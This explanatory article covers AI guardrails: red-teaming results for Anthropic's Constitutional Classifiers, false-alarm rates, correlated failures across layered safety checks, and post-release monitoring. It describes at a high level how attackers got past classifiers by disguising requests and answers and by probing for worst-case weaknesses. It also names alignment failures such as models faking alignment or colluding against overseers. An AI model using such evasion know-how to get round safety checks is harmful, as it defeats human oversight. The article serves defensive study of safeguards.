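Anthropic has published costs, refusal rates and attack results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail system aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a written constitution that lists both forbidden content and permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry. A language model writes examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

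The original January 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that had not appeared in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation, and refusals on Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three steps. They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request. Some replies look harmless by themselves but are dangerous as answers to a particular question. In the version they tested, the exchange classifier also replaced the output classifier. It was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

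To save money, they then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore cost about as much as 33 runs of the large classifier, and the second stage added 10. The first stage made up about 77% of the total cost, so further savings had to come from there.

The final version uses a linear probe for the first stage. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

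final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so the exchange would go ahead with a threshold of zero. A low classifier score can therefore offset a high probe score, but a very high probe score can still lead to a block. This matters for false alarms because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

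Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
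| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

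The security results are less certain because the counts are small. Vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 per 100,000 attack queries with the old design to 0.5 with the final one, which had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the final system were no better than the old one, a test of that size would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, assuming the queries are independent. The improvement over the two middle systems could easily be luck.

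The comparisons were also uneven because the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions partway through. The attackers found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across the test questions) against the two-stage cascade. Experts working outside the reward programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attackers found no universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

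The old design has two reported refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, because Anthropic built it twice. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by the original classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues trained to block chemical-weapons information. Cunningham and colleagues trained new classifiers with the same design to cover a wider range of weapons. They set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In its first week, the rebuilt system refused 0.073% of real traffic.

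The apparent progress depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct when measured from 0.38%, but the drop from the rebuilt system is only 32%. The final system also flags 140,000 more exchanges per billion than the two-stage cascade.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05%. Per billion exchanges, that would be 55 million escalations and 500,000 refusals, so fewer than one escalation in 100 would end in a refusal. A service with 2.5 billion similar exchanges a day would refuse 1.25 million of them. Because the trial blocked nobody, it couldn't measure how often people would reword a blocked question and trigger the system again.

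Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. The difference is probably small, because even if one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at least 80% of the 500,000 refusals would be false alarms.

### What wider safety margins cost

More capable models have brought broader guardrails, which interrupt more people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, partly because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of a trigger, a session of 50 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one. Fable 5's safeguards also covered much more, including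 cybersecurity.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch rather than delay the model for everyone by weeks or months to improve the classifier. It also kept a safety margin by blocking requests that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous subjects.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests switched to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework became much less likely to trigger the classifier, which should help the student asking about captopril. A professional toxicologist or virologist would still often get the weaker model. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many more it missed than the old one.

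The margin can widen again when a model becomes more capable. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, according to its system card, the document describing the model's tests and risks. The safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

OpenAI made a similar choice. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, the Sol model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, so this doesn't mean they prevent ten times as much harm. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

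False alarms also affect companies that build products on these models. Anthropic tells developers using Fable 5 to prepare for refusals, retries on another Claude model and new billing rules. If a developer ignores this advice, its customers may mistake a false alarm for a broken product.

Developers can reduce false alarms for the professionals most likely to trigger them by checking who they are. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. With this approach, the developer depends more on its vetting and on the organisations keeping their access secure.

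Hidden guardrails also prevent users from reporting false alarms, because users don't know about them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's original plan to secretly make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300,000 requests per billion. A researcher whose request was wrongly caught might have spent days looking for a mistake in their own code. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours.

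### Checks that cover several conversations

A message that is harmless alone can be worrying given what the user said the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a guardrail for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user.

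OpenAI tested the notes together with new training on how to use context. In test cases spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. As in OpenAI's earlier tests, the conversations were deliberately hard, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

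A false alarm in a summary can last longer than one in a check on a single message. If a summary wrongly records that a novelist plans to hurt someone, when they were describing a character, ChatGPT may answer their later questions more cautiously until the summary expires. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most users, but it is little evidence about the few people whose summaries are inaccurate.

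### Uneven performance across languages

A guardrail can also work better in one language than another. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a Mozilla.ai project on AI advice for refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers first rated chatbot answers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Common faults, such as unsafe referrals and missing warnings, then became the basis for guardrail policies in English and Farsi. Some guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English.

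As with failure rates, a low average can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of all harmless messages, but 5% of those messages are in a language where it wrongly flags 0.5%. The rate for everyone else is then about 0.026%, so speakers of that language face about 19 times as many false alarms per message. Sharma and colleagues included translated examples when they trained their classifiers, which should narrow such gaps but can't guarantee equal performance across languages.

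The guardrails also often approved answers containing claims they could not verify, such as whether a charity existed or a law was still in force. The project therefore gave them access to web search and other tools, and 35 people at a conference compared the results. The verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. In one case, a search revealed a factual error that the guardrail without tools had missed, and the verdict dropped from a pass to borderline.

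The tools helped some guardrail models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in every check and made about four tool calls per check. GPT-5 Nano averaged one tool call in every five checks, so most of its verdicts were still based on the text alone.

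## How much protection each added layer gives

Developers stack guardrails hoping that each layer will catch what the others miss. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000 harmful cases (1% × 1%). But the cases that get past one layer tend to be difficult, so they are likely to get past the next layer too. A second layer can therefore add far less protection than it would if the misses were independent.

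### Multiplying miss rates

Safety engineers call the use of several protective layers "defence in depth". They often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the appeal of layering by comparing a hypothetical safety technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing.

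Real layers usually fall between these extremes. A formula that holds whether or not the misses are independent is:

P(both miss) = P(layer A misses) × P(layer B misses, given that A missed)

The protection that layer B adds depends on its catch rate for the harmful cases that layer A lets through. Testing B on all harmful cases doesn't measure this rate, because B might catch 99% of all harmful cases but only 20% of the ones that A lets through.

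Multiplying failure probabilities works better for hardware. Two pumps wear out at different times, so a spare usually still works when the main pump breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not hold for software, where failures come from design mistakes. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, and even a program written from scratch may contain similar ones.

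### Why similar layers miss the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics for separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), and their mathematics applies equally well to guardrails. Their model starts from the fact that some cases are harder than others.

The difficulty of a harmful case, t, is the probability that a layer built in a certain way will miss it. Suppose a developer builds two layers separately in that way, perhaps by training a classifier twice on different samples of the same data. In the model, the two layers' misses are independent for any one case, so both miss it with probability t². The pair's miss rate is E[t²], the average of t² over all harmful cases.

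This average depends on how much the difficulty varies. If m is the average difficulty, E[t], the variance is the average of (t − m)². Multiplying out the square gives:

Var(t) = E[t² − 2mt + m²] = E[t²] − 2m² + m² = E[t²] − m²

Rearranged, this becomes:

P(both miss) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

Multiplying the two miss rates gives E[t]², which understates the chance that both layers miss by the variance of t. Because a variance is never negative, two layers built alike can't do better on average than two independent layers, and they do as well only if every case is equally hard.

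Suppose a layer has a 90% miss rate on 1% of harmful cases and a 0.1% miss rate on the other 99%. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. If two such layers have difficulty with the same cases, their combined miss rate is 0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.81%. This is about 81 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Out of 100,000 harmful messages, 1,000 would be hard to catch and 99,000 easy. One layer lets through 900 of the hard messages and 99 of the easy ones. A second layer then catches nearly all of the 99 easy messages but only 90 of the 900 hard ones. The second layer would catch 99% of harmful messages by itself, but it catches only 19% of those the first layer missed.

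Adding more layers of the same kind helps only slowly.

| Number of similar layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.81% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.73% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.59% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.35% |

The developer would need 44 of these layers to reach the miss rate of one in 10,000 that two independent layers would give. A majority vote is even less useful. If the system blocks a message only when at least two of three layers flag it, it misses 97% of the hard cases and about 0.97% of all harmful cases, which is hardly better than one layer.

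The formula also covers a check that samples its own reasoning. If the developer runs the same check twice on each message, t is the chance of a miss on a single run. A second run can catch an easy message that the first missed by chance, but it rarely helps with a message that the check nearly always misjudges.

For checks that always give the same verdict on the same input, the probabilities describe what to expect from building such layers, before the results are known. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, note that the model therefore describes the average of randomly chosen pairs. A particular pair may overlap more or less than average, and the developer has to examine those two layers to find out.

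### Layers with different weak spots

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each case then has two difficulties, t₁ for one method and t₂ for the other, and the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[t₁ × t₂] = E[t₁] × E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

The covariance, Cov(t₁, t₂), is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both layers and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different layers can both fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

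Suppose layer A misses 90% of harmful messages written as computer code, and layer B misses 90% of those in a rare dialect. Each type makes up 1% of harmful messages, no message is both, and each layer misses 0.1% of everything else. Each layer still has an overall miss rate of about 1%. But each catches 99.9% of the type the other mostly misses, so only about 0.0019% of harmful messages, or 2 in 100,000, get past both layers. That is about a fifth of the rate for independent layers and less than 1/400 of the rate for the two similar layers.

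A developer who improves both layers with the same tests can lose some of this diversity. Debugging makes each program more reliable, but it may also make the programs more alike, a trade-off Popov and Littlewood study in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

This could happen with guardrails. Suppose the example has a third group, making up 0.1% of harmful messages, that is hard for both layers. Each layer now misses about 1.09% of harmful messages, and both miss the same 0.083%. The developer then trains both layers on a test set that contains plenty of code and dialect but nothing from the third group. If training makes code and dialect easy for both layers, each layer's miss rate falls from 1.09% to 0.19%. The joint rate falls only from 0.083% to 0.081%, because almost all the joint misses came from the third group. Anyone who looked only at the separate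 rates would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### Experiments with separately written programs

Engineers began testing the independence assumption on software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run together, and a vote decides the output. With three programs, two correct ones can outvote one that makes a mistake, but N programs cost about N times as much as one.

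Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. Each program was extremely reliable by itself, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

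A simplified calculation shows how rare joint failures should have been. If each of 27 programs failed independently on one test in 10,000, any given pair would fail together on one test in 100 million. There are 351 possible pairs, so a million tests would produce only about three or four cases of a pair failing together.

The result was controversial among supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers said that some critics had described their work inaccurately, and that their experiment tested only one aspect of the method, whether the versions fail independently. They had also limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't show that extra versions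 are useless, since a vote can still help when failures overlap only partly.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults that caused the correlated failures. This matters for guardrails because an easy way to add a second layer is to train the same kind of classifier again with small changes.

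Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment of practical size can confirm that software versions fail independently. If two layers each miss one harmful case in 100,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same case about once in 10 billion. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take about 30 billion harmful test cases without a joint miss. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates can't replace that test, because the calculation assumes the independence that the test would have to establish.

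At higher miss rates, developers can measure the overlap directly by collecting harmful test cases that one layer missed and counting how many the other layer catches. In the earlier example with similar layers, 1,000 such cases would be more than enough to show that the second layer misses about 81% of them. The test has to run both layers on every case, because a system that stops at the first block doesn't record what the later layers would have done.

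AI has made research on N-version programming much cheaper. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using language models to write many programs from one specification. However, versions from the same model may well repeat one another's mistakes.

### How much AI models and guardrails overlap

Developers who want a guardrail with different weaknesses might buy it from another company. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested how much AI models' errors overlap on 27,842 shared test items. The median agreement between models was 0.498, where zero is the level expected by chance. After adjustment for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is close to zero.

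In Eckhardt and Lee's model, errors are independent on any one case but coincide overall because some cases are harder. Explaining joint failures this way does not make them less common. The user receives the same answer whether two guardrails both miss a harmful request because it is difficult or because they share a hidden fault. But the explanation does suggest that a developer should look for layers that tend to fail on different kinds of requests.

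Choosing another company's model doesn't guarantee that its failures will be independent. When Zinner grouped models by which items they failed, the groups barely matched the companies that made the models. Zinner warns against concluding that the company is irrelevant, but the number of companies is a poor measure of independence. A new test of ten models also found a small amount of shared failure across model families after adjusting for difficulty. Severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, raising joint failures 4.3-fold.

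Layers can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. In a follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, eight AI systems tried to repair damaged data. Either all eight received the same damaged version, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost the same, at 59.9% with the shared version and 59.2% with separate ones. But all eight failed on 6.98% of items with the shared version, compared with 4.59% with separate ones.

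If the eight systems failed independently at an average rate of about 60%, all eight would fail together on less than 2% of items. Both observed figures are well above that, so the systems had much in common even when they received different versions. The increase from sharing an input is less certain, because the result did not meet the study's criteria for confirmation and the data were artificial. Still, it illustrates how joint failures can increase without the average failure rate showing it. In a guardrail system, a misleading document in the model's context could have a similar effect if every layer read it.

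Anthropic's work on its probe and classifier gives more direct evidence about guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues used rank correlation to compare how the probe and two external classifiers, one larger than the other, scored about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information. Rank correlation is 1 when two guardrails rank all the cases in the same order of suspicion and zero when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the larger classifier was lower than the correlation between the two classifiers.

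Combining the probe with the larger classifier let far fewer attacks through than either did alone. Combining the two classifiers used more computation but brought only a modest improvement. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples as the classifiers, so the difference probably came from its use of the model's internal signals instead of the text.

These results support Littlewood and Miller's argument for building layers in different ways, with two reservations. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight of each guardrail to give the best result on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. Also, rank correlation covers all the attempts, while the joint miss rate depends only on those that both guardrails miss. Two guardrails could rank most attempts differently and still miss some of the same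 ones.

An extra check also works differently for wrong answers than for harmful ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports a benchmark of six reliability layers for systems that use language models to extract records. Voting and self-correction sorted the records by how trustworthy they seemed and withheld the doubtful ones, but did not recover accuracy.

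Withholding a harmful answer is enough to stop it, but withholding a wrong record doesn't give the user the correct one. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 900 right. A check withholds 80 of the 100 wrong records along with 50 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.7% among the 870 records that remain, but the yield, meaning the share of records delivered, drops to 87%. Adding more checks of this kind can't raise the number of correct records delivered above the original 900. InfoQ therefore recommends improving the extraction before adding checks, and judging a system by its yield as well as its accuracy.

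Deterministic checks did better than paid models in the benchmark. A lookup that compares a postcode with an official list, for example, doesn't rely on a language model to assess whether the postcode is plausible. It can't detect a misleading paragraph, but its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the model's.

### Training methods that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai extended the question to alignment techniques, methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. They compared seven techniques on seven failure modes, meaning conditions where a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. These include a sudden jump in a model's abilities, a model that only pretends to be aligned, several models working together against their overseers, and good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

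The table shows how many failure modes some pairs of techniques share. Training on human ratings and training on AI ratings are both common ways to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty.

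| Pair of techniques | Failure modes they share, out of seven |
|---|---|
| AI ratings and weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| Human ratings and AI ratings | 5 |
| Human ratings and debate | 4 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to existing models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Using all three therefore gives less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. The weaknesses of debate and representation engineering overlap much less, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice on a state-of-the-art model.

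The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, looked promising but expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work is used to train a stronger AI. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion, so its place in the comparison is unclear.

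The counts concern catastrophic risks from very capable systems and come from Dung and Mai's own reasoning, which they describe as exploratory. The counts also weight every failure mode equally, although one shared weakness that is almost certain to occur would matter more than five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai judge that all of the seven techniques except Scientist AI depend on aligned behaviour carrying over safely to new situations. If it doesn't, combining those six might not help much.

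### When someone chooses the input

All the averages above assume that harmful cases arrive in some ordinary mix. An attacker looks for the cases that the guardrails handle worst, so the relevant figure is the highest joint miss rate among the requests that the attacker can find. The difference is large in the earlier examples:

| Pair of layers | Average joint miss rate | Joint miss rate on the worst case |
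|---|---|---|
| All cases equally hard | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Built alike | 0.81% | 81% |
| Different weak spots | 0.0019% | 0.09% |

An attacker who finds the hard group gets past two similar layers 81% of the time and ten of them 35% of the time. The layers with different weak spots are much safer because no group in that example is hard for both. But an ordinary test may miss a group that is hard for both. If one harmful message in a million belonged to such a group, the average success rate for attacks would rise by less than 5%, while the worst case would rise from 0.09% to 81%.

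OscarD's Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) points out that an intelligent attacker can aim for the weakest point of each layer. The Swiss cheese picture is misleading here because it shows a hazard travelling in a straight line. A sufficiently capable attacker might get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD gives the example of a state-backed hacker facing consumer antivirus software and firewalls, where one very secure layer would be better than many ordinary ones.

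Feedback also helps an attacker. Two locks with 100 settings each can take 10,000 tries if they reveal nothing until both are right, but at most 200 if each one clicks when it is set correctly. Developers therefore have a reason to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, even though this makes it harder for honest users to understand what went wrong.

Layers that examine different text can still share a weakness. Attackers got past both the input and output classifiers in Anthropic's older system by disguising the request and the answer, which worked because neither classifier compared the two. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It had about half the rate of serious vulnerabilities, so fewer layers probably gave better protection in this case.

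### The case against adding layers

Some critics argue that an added layer can make a system less safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make complex systems harder to understand and can themselves set off accidents. OscarD likewise argues that adding software components makes it harder for developers to reason about the whole defence, and that the components can interfere with one another or give an attacker more to exploit. The earlier fault in Anthropic's test system, which let users receive up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged a reply, was in the software connecting the layers.

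Layers can also share hidden components. In OscarD's example, a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks run on one power supply, so a single power cut disables all three. Guardrails from different companies could depend on the same program to convert uploaded files into text. If that program drops a paragraph, no text classifier receives it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied safety in nuclear weapons programmes, pointed out that someone who knows others are also checking may take less care, and that an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of harmful cases. Two careful reviewers with independent errors would miss 1%. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 35%, together they would miss about 12%, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

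Multiplying miss rates can also create false confidence. A developer with two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases may believe that only one case in 10,000 gets through both, and may release a more dangerous model as a result. If the true rate is 0.81%, the developer's estimate is 81 times too low.

Money and staff are also limited, so OscarD suggests that a very small team may achieve more by concentrating on one layer. OscarD would rather have one strong argument that a superintelligent AI is safe than several vague ones. One commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. Another, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good one can fail, not as an excuse to weaken any of them. OscarD agreed that many strong layers would be ideal but said they may cost too much.

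These objections are strongest against similar layers that people count as independent, and weaker against diverse ones. OscarD accepts that layers with little correlation can be very useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack. The earlier example supports this. Two similar layers miss 0.81% of harmful cases. Adding a third of the same kind, which catches 99% of harmful cases when tested alone, lowers this to 0.73%. Adding instead a layer that catches only 30% of harmful cases, but whose chance of catching a case doesn't depend on how hard it is for the other layers, lowers it to 0.57%.

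This comparison ignores false alarms, which could make the poor layer unusable if it blocked people directly. Its flags could still send cases to a better check or count towards an account review. If the layer has an independent 30% chance of flagging each attempt, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten. An attacker who needs many attempts may therefore lose the account before finding one that works.

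A guardrail layer can make an attack less useful even when it fails to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues measured how disguising requests and answers affects a model's performance. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. An attacker who has to use such a disguise may get past the guardrails and still receive wrong instructions. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises lower accuracy much less than others, and attackers can keep looking for one that lowers it less.

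## Continuous adjustment after release

Some failures get past every guardrail, so developers keep changing a model and the system around it after release. They find a failure, estimate how often it happens, look for the cause, make a change and test it. They then release the change gradually and return to the old version if something gets worse. This works for failures common enough to measure, but rare ones can go unnoticed at every stage. Adjustments have also caused some of the best-known chatbot failures.

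### The adjustment loop

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking a prescribed antidepressant all at once, which can cause withdrawal symptoms. The developer may learn of this from a user's thumbs-down, a doctor's screenshot or an automated monitor, but can't tell from a single report whether the failure happens ten times a day or ten thousand.

To measure the rate of bad answers, the developer defines a bad answer in writing and has an automated judge apply the definition to a random sample of conversations. If the judge finds 40 bad answers in a sample of a million conversations, the rate is about 40 per million, with a 95% range of roughly 29 to 54.

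Engineers often start diagnosing a problem by checking when it became more common. If its rate jumped on the day the developer changed the standing instructions, they can remove one line of the instructions at a time and rerun the same requests, a procedure called ablation. If no recent change fits, the cause may lie in the model's training, where it is much harder to find.

The developer then chooses what to change:

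| Change | Typical speed | In the antidepressant example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Hours | Tell the model to refer such decisions to a doctor | Affects unrelated conversations |
| Guardrail threshold | Hours | Make the output check stricter about medicines | More false alarms |
| Routing | Hours to days | Send these questions to a more careful model | Slower answers, or requests sent to the wrong place |
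| Retraining | Weeks | Train the model on examples of good answers | Unpredictable changes elsewhere |

Developers often start with a quick change and retrain later.

The developer can first test the change in a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did with its probe and classifier, while users still get answers from the old version. This works better for a new guardrail, which only has to score existing text, than for a new model. Users never reply to the new model's answers, so the developer can't see how those conversations would have continued.

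In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the change first, then 10%, then everyone. Before each expansion, the developer compares users who have the change with those who still have the old version. If the new version does worse, the developer rolls it back, which requires keeping the old version ready to run. A rollback prevents further failures but doesn't undo harm that has already happened, for example to someone who has stopped taking their medicine.

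### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

OpenAI described one round of this loop in October 2025. It covered conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company listed five steps: define the possible harms, begin to measure them, have outside experts check the definitions, change the model and product, and keep measuring.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, including by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. OpenAI retrained the model, widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. Because it made several changes, the results don't show how much each one helped.

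The headline result was a 65% to 80% fall in responses that didn't fully meet OpenAI's policy. The size of the improvement depends on the measure:

| Area | Fall in live traffic | Undesired responses on the hard test | Fall on the hard test | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
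| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

The first two measures compare the new version of GPT-5 with the August 2025 version, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The hard tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so 8% is far above the failure rate in ordinary use. Hard cases make progress easier to measure, because a model that already passes a test almost every time has little room to improve its score.

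OpenAI used the same written definitions to teach the model and to grade it. A higher score therefore shows that the model follows those definitions more closely, but clinicians might disagree with some of them. Since clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, a difference of a few percentage points on these tests may mean little.

Live measurements have a different weakness. The relevant conversations are so rare that a small change in how OpenAI detects them can shift the result noticeably. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and the model answers 100 of them badly, a rate of 10%. The developer then widens the detector, which adds 1,000 milder conversations with only 10 bad answers. The rate drops to 5.5% even though the model hasn't changed.

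OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its methods will change. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced one such change, new evaluations that simulate extended conversations. The improvements of 16% to 52% reported in May were increases in safe responses on special tests of long or linked conversations, so they can't be added directly to the earlier fall in undesired responses.

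The October update had few visible side effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 kinds of forbidden content. The October version did better on all but extremism, where the share of acceptable answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Chance alone would typically shift either figure by about one percentage point, so the rise in invented answers is probably real.

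According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the hard mental-health test than the October version of GPT-5, though still better than the August version. A developer that replaces its models every few months has to check each time that earlier fixes still work.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can test a new model before release by having it answer old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge counts the failures. After release, OpenAI checks this forecast by having the same judge examine real traffic.

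The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of failure. When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replay had predicted the right direction 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare the replay with OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

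Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, but it was no better on average. It did better when rates had really changed, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such categories.

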